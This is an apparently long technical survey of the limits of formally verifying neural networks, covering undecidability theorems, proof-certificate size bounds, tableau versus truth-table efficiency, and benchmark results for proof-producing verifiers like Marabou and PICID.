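A search can go on forever even when the question is easy. Let N(s, t) mean that state t comes directly after state s. From the premise that every state has a successor, it doesn't follow that the controller never accelerates. A prover that tries to derive it anyway gets this:

```
1. ∀s ∃t N(s, t)     premise: every state has a successor
2. ∃s A(s)           negated specification: it accelerates somewhere
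3. A(c1)             from 2, c1 is new
4. ∃t N(c1, t)       from 1
5. N(c1, c2)         from 4, c2 is new
6. ∃t N(c2, t)       from 1
7. N(c2, c3)         from 6, c3 is new
   ...
```

Every new state needs a successor, and the existential rule has to give it a new name. The only branch contains no negated formula, so it can never close, but there is always another rule to apply.

A person sees the pattern after a few lines. There is a counterexample with a single state that is its own successor and in which the controller accelerates. The prover does not find it because the rule forbids reusing c1. Some provers try old constants before introducing new ones and would stop here with N(c1, c1).

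That remedy fails if N means "later than" and we add two premises: no state is later than itself, and if c is later than b and b is later than a, then c is later than a. Every counterexample then has infinitely many states. A prover could have a special test for this pattern too, but every prover will miss some searches that never end. A program that recognised all of them could decide validity, which Church and Turing's theorem rules out.

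### Finding a certificate and checking one

A checker can decide whether a finished tableau is closed, because it only has to go through finitely many lines. Undecidability limits which certificates a prover can find, but a certificate it does find is as trustworthy as one for an easy problem.

It is hard for a user to know when to give up the search. If an hour passes without a result, the claim may be false, or it may have a closed tableau that would take another minute or another thousand years to find. No computable function of the claim's length bounds the size of the tableau, so nobody can calculate from that length how long to search before concluding that the claim is false.

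### Why ReLU networks escape the theorem

Church and Turing's theorem is about validity, which means truth in all structures. The sentence "x + y = y + x for all x and y" is not valid, because "+" could stand for joining two words, where the order matters. A query about a neural network is only about truth in one fixed structure, where the variables are real numbers, "+" is addition and "≤" is the usual order.

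Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) show that such questions are decidable for ReLU networks. The notes start from linear real arithmetic, whose formulas compare sums of rational multiples of variables and combine these comparisons with "not", "or" and "some", from which "and" and "every" are defined. To decide whether a formula has a solution, Bollig writes real numbers as infinite strings of digits and builds a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads such strings. The formula has a solution exactly when the automaton accepts at least one string, which a program can check by inspecting the automaton's states and transitions.

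The language has no symbol for a neural network, so Bollig adds one and then shows how to eliminate it. Each ReLU neuron becomes a disjunction of its two phases, which is the disjunction that a phase split breaks up. These formulas, joined layer by layer, describe the whole network. The translation takes polynomial time.

Besides the usual verification query, this language can express that two networks always choose the same action, or that a decision never depends on some protected feature of the input. It can also alternate "every" and "some", as in "for every braking force y between 0 and 1, some state x makes the controller apply it". A proof tree with Farkas vectors at its leaves does not cover this last property directly, because it only shows that no bad input exists. Here the prover would have to supply a suitable x for every y.

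Formulas with alternating quantifiers also take a lot of computation to decide. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) point out in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* that the general method of eliminating quantifiers has a doubly exponential lower bound, even for linear formulas.

The ordinary query, whether some input violates a linear property, is easier to decide. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of phases, and each combination leaves only linear constraints, which a program can solve in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that finding a violation is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a program can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Here "yes" means that a violation exists, so a certificate of safety is evidence for "no", and membership in NP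 does not guarantee that such evidence is short.

An earlier proof by Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as the short evidence. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in this proof, because nobody had shown that a violating input can be written with reasonably few digits. They instead use the phase of each neuron as evidence, which takes one choice per neuron. The remaining constraints are linear with rational coefficients, and by a standard theorem, if such constraints have a solution, they have one of polynomial length. A network that violates its specification therefore does so on some input of polynomial length, which closes the gap.

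To show that the problem is hard, they turn logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle asks for truth values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of the form "p or q or r", where some of the letters may be negated. With 1 for true and 0 for false, simple neurons can do the work:

| Purpose | Function | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Force x to be 0 or 1 | ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) | for x from 0 to 1 and small ε, equals ε only at 0 and 1 |
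| "not p" | 1 − p | swaps 0 and 1 |
| "p or q or r" | 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) | 0 if all three are 0, otherwise 1 |
| All n clauses true | sum of the n clause values | equals n only if every clause is true |

An input solves the puzzle if it gives the first function the value ε for every variable and the last function the value n. A fast method for finding violations would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks in which every weight and bias is zero, a fixed negative value or a fixed positive value. But if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the problem takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

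### Polynomials, exponentials and sine

Many properties of physical systems aren't linear. A car's braking distance, for example, grows with the square of its speed. Alfred Tarski proved that sentences about the real numbers remain decidable when their constraints are polynomial, meaning that variables can be multiplied together. But the leaves of a closed tableau would need a new kind of evidence. The constraint v² + 1 ≤ 0 is contradictory, but linear reasoning misses the contradiction because it treats v² as an ordinary variable that could equal −1. The checker would also need a rule that squares are never negative.

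Two standard activation functions, the sigmoid and tanh, contain the exponential function. The sigmoid is σ(x) = exp(x) / (exp(x) + 1). Tarski asked whether the theory of the real numbers remains decidable once exp is added, and the problem has been open since the 1950s. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove that this theory is decidable if and only if verification is decidable for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a rarer function called NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

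One direction follows by substitution. Each equation y = σ(x) in the network is replaced with (exp(x) + 1)·y = exp(x), which is equivalent and can be written in Tarski's language. Similar equations replace tanh and NLReLU.

The other direction has to rebuild Tarski's language out of activation functions, and it begins with the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1:

```
inverse of sigmoid at x         ln(x) − ln(1 − x)
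minus 2 · inverse of tanh at x  − ln(1 + x) + ln(1 − x)
plus NLReLU(x)                  + ln(1 + x)
---------------------------------------------------
sum                             ln(x)
```

For x above 1, NLReLU(x − 1) equals ln(x). A query can then express multiplication of positive numbers, because ln(a·b) = ln(a) + ln(b), and multiplication of other numbers by splitting into cases by sign. It can also express exp(1/(1 + x²)). Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed that deciding formulas with this restricted exponential would solve Tarski's problem.

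The second direction depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. The theorem doesn't settle whether verification is easier than Tarski's problem for networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer. In 2023 they knew of no algorithm that always terminates with a correct answer for deeper ones. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that Tarski's problem has a positive answer if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true, so verification may well be decidable for deeper networks too.

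Gao and colleagues recall that adding sine, which appears in the equations of a pendulum or a turning vehicle, to real arithmetic makes even sentences of the form "there are numbers such that ..." undecidable. This is because sine can be used to define the integers. π can be defined as the number between 3 and 4 whose sine is 0, and sin(π·n) = 0 exactly when n is an integer. A formula can therefore express that a polynomial equation has an integer solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no program can decide this for all equations. The construction needs n to range without limit, so it fails if the angle stays between −π and π, where sine has only three zeros.

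### Properties with no time limit

So far the controller has acted once, but in a feedback loop it acts repeatedly, and each action affects the state it sees next. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) studies loops with one or more neural controllers, possibly with memory, in an environment that may respond in several ways. It assumes that linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" can describe everything in the loop, as they can for ReLU networks.

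A property with a time limit is decidable. For "no collision within ten steps", a verifier makes ten copies of the controller and the environment, and feeds the state from each copy into the next. The number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps. If the controller has 100 ReLUs, the query has 1,000, plus any that the environment adds. This is an ordinary ReLU query and has the same kind of closed tableau.

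Hosseini and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable without a time limit, because a loop can simulate a Minsky machine. This is a very simple computer with a few counters, whose program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or test whether it is zero. The loop can store each counter as a number in its memory. Adding and subtracting 1 are linear, and ReLU(1 − n) performs the test, since it is 1 when n = 0 and 0 when n is 1 or more. Further ReLUs can keep track of the current line of the program. If the controller accelerates only when the program halts, then proving that it never accelerates means proving that the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for all Minsky machines. The problem remains undecidable when values are limited to a bounded range, because the memory can store the counter n as 2⁻ⁿ.

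This result is worse for certificates than Church and Turing's because it leaves some true claims without one. In first-order logic, every valid claim has a closed tableau, and only the search on an invalid claim may never end. In a feedback loop, a program can find any violation of a safety property by checking one step, then two, then three. Suppose every safe loop also had a certificate in some format whose checker always halts and never accepts a false claim. A program could then alternate between checking one more step and testing one more candidate certificate. One of the two would eventually succeed, so the program would decide an undecidable problem. Therefore, in any such format, some safe loops have no certificate, and a better prover or a longer search cannot help with them, although many other loops have an invariant that proves them safe. The same argument applies to unlimited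 sine, because a program can also find any whole-number solution by trying the candidates in turn.

### Networks whose input has no size limit

The same difficulty arises without a physical system when a network reads inputs of any length. Bollig proves that the emptiness problem, which asks whether a given network accepts any input sequence, is undecidable for recurrent networks. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that the corresponding problem is undecidable for state space models, a newer family of sequence models, by reducing the halting problem for Minsky machines to it.

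*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether some input text makes a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, output 1. It considers only encoders, which read a text and classify it, and proves that no algorithm answers this question for all of them. The question remains undecidable even when the number of bits the network calculates with grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. A program can find any text that makes an encoder output 1 by trying all texts in order of length, so by the same argument as for feedback loops, some encoders never output 1 and have no certificate of it. The undecidability proof uses an idealised encoder with hard attention, which looks only at the highest-scoring positions, and with position markers that can compute sums.

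Either of two restrictions makes the question decidable again. The first limits the length of the text to n. The problem is then NP-complete if n is written in unary, as n symbols. If n is written in binary, where 20 digits can express a limit of a million, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a program can check in exponential time. The second restriction fixes the number of bits used in arithmetic, which leaves the problem at least as hard as any in NEXPTIME.

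Because real hardware uses fixed-width arithmetic, every property of a controller in a feedback loop is also decidable in principle, provided the model of its environment is finite. If the controller and a simulated environment together store ten 32-bit numbers, the loop has at most 2³²⁰ states, and a program could decide a property by visiting them all. No computer could complete such a search in practice, so a verifier needs a method that avoids checking every state individually.

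Graph networks show more precisely where the line runs. They read a set of nodes with connections between them, and a traffic controller might use one for a varying number of vehicles. In each layer, a node collects information from its neighbours. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, prove two results:

- If the network classifies whole graphs of unlimited size, no algorithm can verify it. The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable puzzle about lining up pairs of words so that both rows spell the same string.
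- If the network classifies a single node, and each node has a limited number of neighbours, verification is decidable.

The second case is decidable because information travels only one connection per layer. With two layers and at most three neighbours per node, the output at a node depends on at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 nodes. There are finitely many ways to connect them, and each gives an ordinary ReLU query. A graph classifier adds up the results from all nodes, so the number of nodes its output depends on has no such limit. Sälzer and Lange leave the cases between these two open.

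### True properties that the axioms cannot prove

Restricting attention to the real numbers made validity easier to decide, but restricting attention to the whole numbers, with addition and multiplication, makes it harder. Kurt Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that, for every consistent list of axioms that a program can generate and that includes basic arithmetic, some true sentence about whole numbers does not follow from the axioms.

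Gödel also proved completeness, and the two theorems are compatible. Completeness guarantees a proof of every sentence that is true in all structures where the axioms hold. The axioms of arithmetic hold for the ordinary numbers, but also in non-standard structures that contain extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. A sentence can be true of the ordinary numbers but false in one of these structures. If a prover puts the axioms and the negation of that sentence at the root, the tableau never closes. It has an infinite open branch, which describes a counterexample that is not an ordinary number.

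A feedback loop can have a property that a given list of axioms cannot prove. Suppose the loop simulates a program that goes through every proof from some list of axioms, one per cycle, and the controller accelerates only if the program finds a proof of 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the controller never accelerates. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the controller never accelerates. Stronger axioms can prove this, but they cannot prove their own consistency.

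Training is very unlikely to produce this controller. Undecidability theorems cover whole classes, including members that nobody would build. They show that no verifier can handle every loop or every transformer, which doesn't imply that a particular braking controller is hard to verify. For many controllers, a proof may be easy to find.

### Deciding up to a small error

Gao and colleagues respond to these negative results by dropping the requirement for an exact answer. The theorems about sine apply to procedures that must answer exactly, even when a property holds or fails by a margin of zero. Engineers rarely rely on a property with no margin, because a sensor error or a gust of wind could make it fail. If the procedure may be wrong by a small amount δ that the user chooses, the problem becomes decidable for every computable function of real numbers, including exp, sine and the solutions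 of most differential equations in control.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, state the idea in the form that suits refutation. Given a negated specification and a δ, the procedure returns one of two answers:

- **Unsatisfiable.** No state satisfies the negated specification, so the property holds exactly.
- **δ-satisfiable.** Some state satisfies a weakened version, in which each inequality may fail by up to δ.

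Only the second answer is approximate. This suits a certificate, since a closed tableau has to support only the first answer. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal, a solver built on this theory that produces logical proofs of its answers. The paper proposes using these proofs to certify control designs and checking them with an interactive theorem prover.

The procedure may fail to prove a true property that holds with no margin. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the property be x² ≥ 0. The negated specification is x² < 0, and the weakened version is x² < δ. Since x = 0 satisfies this for every positive δ, the procedure may return "δ-satisfiable" however small δ is. The property x² ≥ −0.01, by contrast, holds with a margin of 0.01. With δ = 0.001, its weakened negation is x² < −0.009, which no x satisfies, so the procedure must return "unsatisfiable".

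A user who keeps reducing δ will eventually prove any property that holds with a margin. But the user may keep reducing δ forever if the property has no margin, and may not know whether it has one. Gao and colleagues prove that in an undecidable theory, whether a sentence has such a margin is also undecidable.

The method also requires a finite range for every variable. This rules out using sine to encode the whole numbers, but also rules out properties without a time limit. Gao and colleagues show that the general problem is undecidable if either the tolerance or the finite ranges are missing. With both, the problem is NP-complete for "there are numbers such that ..." sentences with exp and sine. That complexity is moderate for this field, and the same as for ReLU networks with exact answers.

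### What a failed search means

Even for a decidable property, a verifier may run out of time, in which case the user learns nothing about the controller. It may also fail because it approximates. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of a small recurrent network whose output is always 0. A quick method that tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each variable bounds the output between 0 and 1 after the first step, 0 and 2 after the second, and 0 and 3 after the third. It therefore returns "unknown" when used to check whether the output is at most 2 after three steps, while an exact encoding proves the property. The last column below covers exact searches run without a time limit, which may never stop.

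| Property class | Decidable? | What a failed search tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| First-order claim about all structures | Only semi-decidable: every valid claim has a closed tableau | If the search stops, the open branch is a counterexample. If it goes on, nothing |
| ReLU network, linear property | Yes; finding a violation is NP-complete | There is a violating input, and the open branch gives it |
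| ReLU network, linear property that alternates "every" and "some" | Yes, at a much higher worst-case cost | The property is false |
| Polynomial constraints on real numbers | Yes, at a high cost | The property is false |
| Network with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU | Open; equivalent to Tarski's exponential problem | Nothing, unless the search finds a violating input |
| Real arithmetic with sine, unlimited ranges | No | Nothing; the property may be true and have no certificate |
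| ReLU feedback loop, fixed number of steps | Yes | There is a violating run, and the open branch gives it |
| ReLU feedback loop, no time limit | No | Nothing; a violation may come later, or the loop may be safe and have no certificate |
| Recurrent network, transformer encoder or graph classifier, unlimited input size | No | Nothing; a longer input may violate the property, or there may be no certificate |
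| Transformer encoder, limited input length or fixed-width arithmetic | Yes, but up to NEXPTIME-hard | There is a violating input |
| Arithmetic of whole numbers | No | Nothing; the property may be true but unprovable from the chosen axioms |
| Computable functions, finite ranges, tolerance δ | Yes, up to δ | The property is false, or an error of at most δ would make it false |

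## Theorems on how small a closed tableau can be

A safe ReLU network always has a proof tree, but the tree may be too large to store or check. With n ReLUs, the tree needs at most 2ⁿ leaves, because no branch has to split the same ReLU twice. The certificate at each leaf can be small, since Gokavarapu (2025) states in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* that any contradictory set of linear inequalities in d variables has a Farkas certificate that uses at most d + 1 of them. The size of the proof therefore depends mainly on the number of splits, which *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns could be exponential in the number of neurons.

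### Short certificates for every network

In the 1970s, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow gave the standard definition of a proof system as a checker that reads a claim and a proposed proof, runs in time polynomial in their combined length, and accepts at least one proof of every true claim and no proof of a false one. Textbook tableaux, truth tables and proof trees with Farkas vectors all qualify. The definition does not limit the length of proofs. A system is polynomially bounded if there is a fixed polynomial p such that every true claim of length n has a proof of length at most p(n).

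Cook and Reckhow proved that propositional logic has a polynomially bounded proof system exactly when NP = coNP. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short evidence. Whether a ReLU network is safe is one of them, since a violating input shows that it is not. Isac and colleagues point out that the same condition governs certificates for networks:

1. Finding a violation is NP-complete, so safety is coNP-complete. A program can translate any problem in coNP into a question about whether some network is safe, in polynomial time.
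2. Suppose that every safe network had a certificate of polynomial size that a program could check in polynomial time.
3. Then "this network is safe" would have short evidence, which would put safety in NP.
4. By the translation in step 1, every problem in coNP would be in NP too, and the two classes would be equal.

Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they differ, some safe networks have no short certificate in any format. If they are equal, short certificates exist in some format, but not necessarily as closed tableaux.

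Sälzer and Lange showed that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that safety stays coNP-hard for these networks for every output threshold and every input region that contains an open set, however small the region.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, unless randomised algorithms can solve all problems in NP quickly, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on the copies of every network made by adding random noise to each weight and bias. The hardness therefore does not depend on weights that line up too exactly to arise in training. The proof turns a formula with m clauses into a network with four ReLUs per clause, whose largest output is (m − u)/3 if the best truth assignment leaves u clauses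 false. The formulas come from a known hard problem in which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of them false, so the largest outputs in the two cases differ by at least m/30. Noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 also shifts the output by an amount that grows with m, but the shift is small enough relative to this gap that the noise changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

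The theorem is about decision time, but its construction also bears on certificates. If nearly all noisy copies of every safe network had short certificates, a prover could convince a checker that a formula is unsatisfiable. The checker would pick the noise at random, and the prover would supply a certificate for the resulting network. If this worked for all unsatisfiable formulas, many complexity classes that theorists believe to be different would be equal, which they consider nearly as unlikely as NP = coNP. Neither the theorem nor this argument implies that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

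### Short certificates for particular networks

These theorems concern networks as a class, and a given controller may still have a short proof. For example, if the input range fixes the phase of every ReLU, a single Farkas vector closes the root.

The number of inputs also matters. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* proves that verifying a shallow network takes time polynomial in the number of neurons when everything else about the problem stays fixed. This is because the ReLUs divide the input space into relatively few regions. In a network with one hidden layer and three inputs, each ReLU changes phase along a plane. Soltanalian tests such networks with 32 ReLUs, which have about 4.3 billion combinations of phases. But 32 planes cut space into at most 5,489 regions, and except in special arrangements of the planes, no input produces any of the other combinations.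 To find the largest output exactly, Soltanalian only had to consider 8,436 places where three planes or faces of the input box could meet.

A proof tree benefits in the same way, because it can close a branch as soon as no input fits the phases on it. For these networks it needs at most 32 × 5,489 = 175,648 splits, again leaving aside exceptional arrangements. The number of regions can grow like nᵈ for n ReLUs and d inputs, so the bound is encouraging for a controller that reads a few sensor values, but not for one that reads a camera image.

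### Where tableaux lose to truth tables

Cook and Reckhow also introduced a way to compare proof systems. System A polynomially simulates system B if a program can turn every B-proof into an A-proof of the same claim in polynomial time. Every claim with a B-proof then has an A-proof that is at most polynomially longer.

D'Agostino (1992), in *Are Tableaux an improvement on truth-tables?*, proves that the textbook tableau cannot polynomially simulate truth tables. This is surprising because a truth table, which lists every combination of truth values, looks like a very crude proof.

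One family of formulas shows the gap. Take k atoms, which are statements that can be true or false, and write down all 2ᵏ clauses that contain each atom exactly once, either plain or negated. Every row of the truth table makes exactly one clause false, so the clauses cannot all be true. For k = 2, they are:

```
1. p ∨ q      2. p ∨ ¬q      3. ¬p ∨ q      4. ¬p ∨ ¬q

                     split 1
                /               \
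               p                 q
            split 3           split 2
           /      \          /      \
         ¬p        q        p        ¬q
       closed   split 4  split 4   closed
                /    \    /    \
              ¬p     ¬q  ¬p     ¬q
           closed closed closed closed
```

The two middle branches both contain p and q, so the tableau examines the same situation twice. A truth table examines it once.

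This repetition gets much worse as k grows. Assume the prover always breaks up a whole clause before starting another, so each clause produces k branches. The first clause gives k open branches with one atom decided on each. On each of these, the next useful clause gives k − 1 branches that decide another atom and stay open, and so on. A clause that contains a literal already on the branch doesn't help, because one of its k branches adds nothing new. Every closed tableau therefore has at least k × (k − 1) × … × 1 = k! branches.

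| k | Clauses, and rows in the truth table: 2ᵏ | Branches in a textbook tableau: at least k! | Leaves with exclusive splits: 2ᵏ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 120 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 | 512 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 524,288 |

The formula contains k × 2ᵏ literals, and the size of its truth table is at most about the square of that. k! grows faster than any polynomial in the formula's length. For some other formulas, the truth table is far larger than the tableau. If the premises include p and ¬p, a tableau closes at once, while each further atom doubles the number of rows in the truth table.

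### Exclusive splits

D'Agostino traces the failure to the principle of bivalence, which states that every statement is either true or false. The disjunctive rule does not use this principle, since X and Y may both be true. The KE calculus, which Marco Mondadori proposed, has a single branching rule, which splits on X and ¬X. Disjunctions no longer branch: from X ∨ Y and ¬X, the prover simply adds Y. For k = 2 this gives two leaves instead of six:

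```
          p                         ¬p
       q     from 3              q     from 1
       ¬q    from 4              ¬q    from 2
       closed                    closed
```

For larger k, the prover splits on k − 1 of the atoms. On each branch, one clause yields the last atom and another yields its negation. KE can also simulate every step of a textbook tableau. Where the tableau branches into X and Y, KE splits on X and derives Y on the branch with ¬X. The smallest KE proof is therefore never much larger than the smallest tableau, and is sometimes far smaller.

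A phase split is already of this kind, except that its branches overlap at input 0. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) treats the phase of each ReLU as a variable that a split sets to true or false. Gokavarapu proves that if two whole branches assign different phases to some ReLUs, they share only situations in which all of those ReLUs have input 0 and output 0. A proof tree may still have 2ⁿ leaves, but because its branches overlap so little, repeated work cannot make its size grow like n!.

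One of Soltanalian's networks encodes the clause family for k = 3. Every truth assignment makes one of the eight clauses false, so the output never exceeds (8 − 1)/3 = 7/3. The network has 32 ReLUs, but eight leaves are enough to prove that the output stays below 2.4. Twenty-four of the ReLUs change phase where one of the three inputs equals ½. Splitting one of them for each input gives the same eight cases as the truth table, and bound lemmas then fix the other 21. The remaining eight ReLUs need no splits because they only lower the output, and the linear constraints f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b already give a lower bound on how much they subtract.

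A prover can still choose exclusive splits badly. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes a small network in which splitting on one ReLU closes a branch immediately, while splitting on another only determines which of two inputs is larger and forces further splits. The toy network with a two-leaf and a three-leaf tree behaved the same way.

### Lemmas and the cut rule

A cut splits a branch on A and ¬A, where A is any formula the prover chooses. Cuts let the prover use lemmas in a tableau. Closing the branch with ¬A proves A, and the other branch can use A any number of times. Without cuts, the prover has to repeat the proof of A wherever it uses A.

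Suppose a controller is safe at step 0, and whenever it is safe at one step it is safe at the next. To prove that it is safe at step 1,024, a cut-free tableau has to apply the second premise 1,024 times. With cuts, the prover can show that safety at any step t implies safety at step t + 2 by using the premise twice. Using that lemma twice gives t + 4, and the tenth lemma built this way reaches t + 1,024. Not counting the arithmetic on step numbers, the proof needs about twenty applications instead of 1,024.

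Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that cuts are never necessary, because a procedure can remove them from any proof. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed how much longer proofs in first-order logic can become without cuts. They found sequences of formulas whose proofs with cuts grow slowly, while the length of the shortest cut-free proof of the n-th formula grows like a tower of n twos, 2^(2^(2^…)). The first four values of this tower are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth has 19,729 digits.

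The loss for a ReLU query cannot be this large, since a tree with 2ⁿ leaves always exists, but an exponential loss would still make a certificate useless. Bound lemmas recover part of the benefit of cuts, because they are cuts on statements about a single variable, such as f2 ≤ 0. A prover cannot store a relation between several neurons as a bound lemma, even if it needs that relation many times.

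Cuts can also help with claims about whole classes of networks. In *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth*, Myrisiotis (2026) considers networks with integer weights and at most K hidden layers, none of which can compute the maximum of more than 2ᴷ numbers exactly. For fixed K and a given description length, the claim that every such network gets the maximum wrong on some input covers exponentially many networks. Myrisiotis shows that this claim has a polynomial-size proof in a tree-shaped calculus that allows cuts on a limited class of formulas, but claims no lower bound on proof length.

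### Sharing work between branches

A tree has to copy a subproof into every branch that needs it. Suppose a verifier splits ten ReLUs and then proves that two others cannot both be active, for reasons unrelated to the first ten. The tree repeats that proof on up to 1,024 branches, while a proof in the form of a directed graph contains it once and points to it from each branch.

Resolution proofs can be exponentially larger as trees than as graphs. Resolution is a proof system that combines "A or x" and "B or not x" into "A or B" until it derives the empty clause. Eli Ben-Sasson, Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson found formulas that have resolution graphs of size proportional to n but whose resolution trees all have size exponential in n/log n.

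Modern solvers produce graphs by learning clauses, and *PICID* does this for ReLU networks. It connects CaDiCaL, a solver for propositional formulas, to the network verifier Marabou:

1. CaDiCaL sets the phases of some ReLUs.
2. Marabou looks for a contradiction between these phases and the network's linear constraints. If it finds one, it returns a Farkas vector.
3. PICID traces the vector back to the phases it depends on and turns them into a conflict clause.
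4. CaDiCaL combines clauses by resolution. If it derives the empty clause, the network is safe.

The finished proof contains only one derivation of each clause, however many later steps use the clause. PICID also saves the result of tracing each lemma to avoid repeating that work.

The evaluation compares PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format but does not learn clauses this way. Its benchmarks include ACAS Xu, a set of networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. Each cell below gives the figures for Marabou, PICID, and PICID with 16 processor cores, in that order. Checking times are averages over the queries that all methods solved.

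| Benchmark | Neurons per network | Safe (UNSAT) queries solved | Average checking time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 82 / 95 / 110 | 395 / 114 / 288 |
| CERSYVE | 64–198 | 7 / 8 / 10 | 103 / 27 / 27 |
| SAFENLP | 128 | 202 / 246 / 263 | 62 / 10 / 15 |
| MNIST_FC | 512–1,024 | 165 / 209 / 215 | 8.4 / 2.9 / 7.9 |

On a single core, PICID's proofs take roughly a third to a sixth as long to check. Clause learning is a plausible cause but may not be the only one, because PICID also chooses its splits differently. The parallel runs give some further support for clause learning as a cause. With 16 cores, the workers do not share the clauses they learn, so they may prove the same facts separately. These runs find proofs faster, but on three of the four benchmarks the proofs take longer to check. *PICID* suggests this duplication as the reason and leaves clause sharing to future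 work. More than 99% of PICID's proofs were valid.

A shorter certificate can also take longer to check. NeuralSAT, another verifier with clause learning, found 135 safe queries on ACAS Xu. Its proofs are compact because they omit details, which the checker has to reconstruct by calling an optimisation solver many times. Checking took an average of 731 seconds on the shared queries, compared with 114 seconds for PICID on one core.

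### A safe network without a small proof tree

The argument from NP and coNP covers every format but depends on an unproved assumption. A lower bound for proof trees alone could do without the assumption. Nobody seems to have published one specifically for ReLU networks, but an example from integer programming carries over. In 1974 Robert Jeroslow described a simple problem about numbers that must be 0 or 1, and showed that branch-and-bound, which also works by splitting cases and solving linear constraints, needs an exponentially large tree for it. A network with 41 ReLUs can express the same problem:

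```
input range               0 ≤ xi ≤ 1           for i = 1, …, 41
network                   fi = ReLU(2·xi − 1)
negated specification     fi ≥ xi for every i,  and  x1 + … + x41 = 20.5
```

If a ReLU is active, fi = 2·xi − 1, which is at least xi only when xi = 1. If it is inactive, fi = 0, so xi must be 0. The inputs are therefore all 0 or 1, so their sum is a whole number and cannot be 20.5.

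A proof tree cannot use this shortcut. Until the verifier splits a ReLU, the linear constraints allow fi = xi for any value between 0 and 1, and simplex can find fractions that bring the sum to 20.5. Bound lemmas don't help at first, because each undecided input could still be 0 or 1. A branch can close only after it has fixed at least 20 ReLUs in the same phase.

There are about 538 billion combinations of phases in which exactly 20 or 21 ReLUs are active. A leaf with 20 ReLUs fixed in the same phase covers at most 22 of them: the one in which all the others have the opposite phase, and the 21 in which exactly one of the others shares it. The tree therefore has more than 24 billion leaves. A clause-learning proof also needs more than 24 billion clauses, because each conflict clause has to include at least 20 ReLUs in the same phase and so rules out at most 22 of these combinations.

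A checker that included the rule "a sum of whole numbers is a whole number" could accept a certificate of about a hundred lines. The rule would become part of the trusted base, and the prover would need a way to detect when to use it.

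## Measurements of proof-producing verifiers

The lower bounds on proof size come from networks designed to be hard, so certificate size and checking time for trained networks have to be measured. The most detailed measurements come from a single verifier, Marabou.

### The 2022 evaluation on ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou and tested it on the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. They checked four properties on each network, for a total of 180 queries. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of them and produced a proof tree for each of those.

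The trees had over 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query. The checker rejected 77 of them because their Farkas vectors did not produce a contradiction. The rejected leaves came from 16 queries, and the other 97 queries passed in full. Most of the 16 had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many, and Isac and colleagues suspect that its equations contain very small coefficients.

They then passed the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general solver for logic and arithmetic, which found each one contradictory in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore right, though some of its recorded reasons were wrong. For the repaired leaves, the user has to trust cvc5 too, unless it supplies a proof that the checker can read.

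Proof production increased the running time by 5.7% on average. The paper reports that checking was faster than solving by "a factor of 66.5% on average", which could mean that checking took about a third of the solving time or about two thirds.

The 5.7% seems to measure the extra bookkeeping for proofs but not the loss of some of Marabou's methods for tightening the bounds on variables. The proof mechanism covered only some of Marabou's many methods, and Isac and colleagues switched the others off for the experiments. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* lists this loss and memory use as the two ways in which proofs limit how far a verifier scales.

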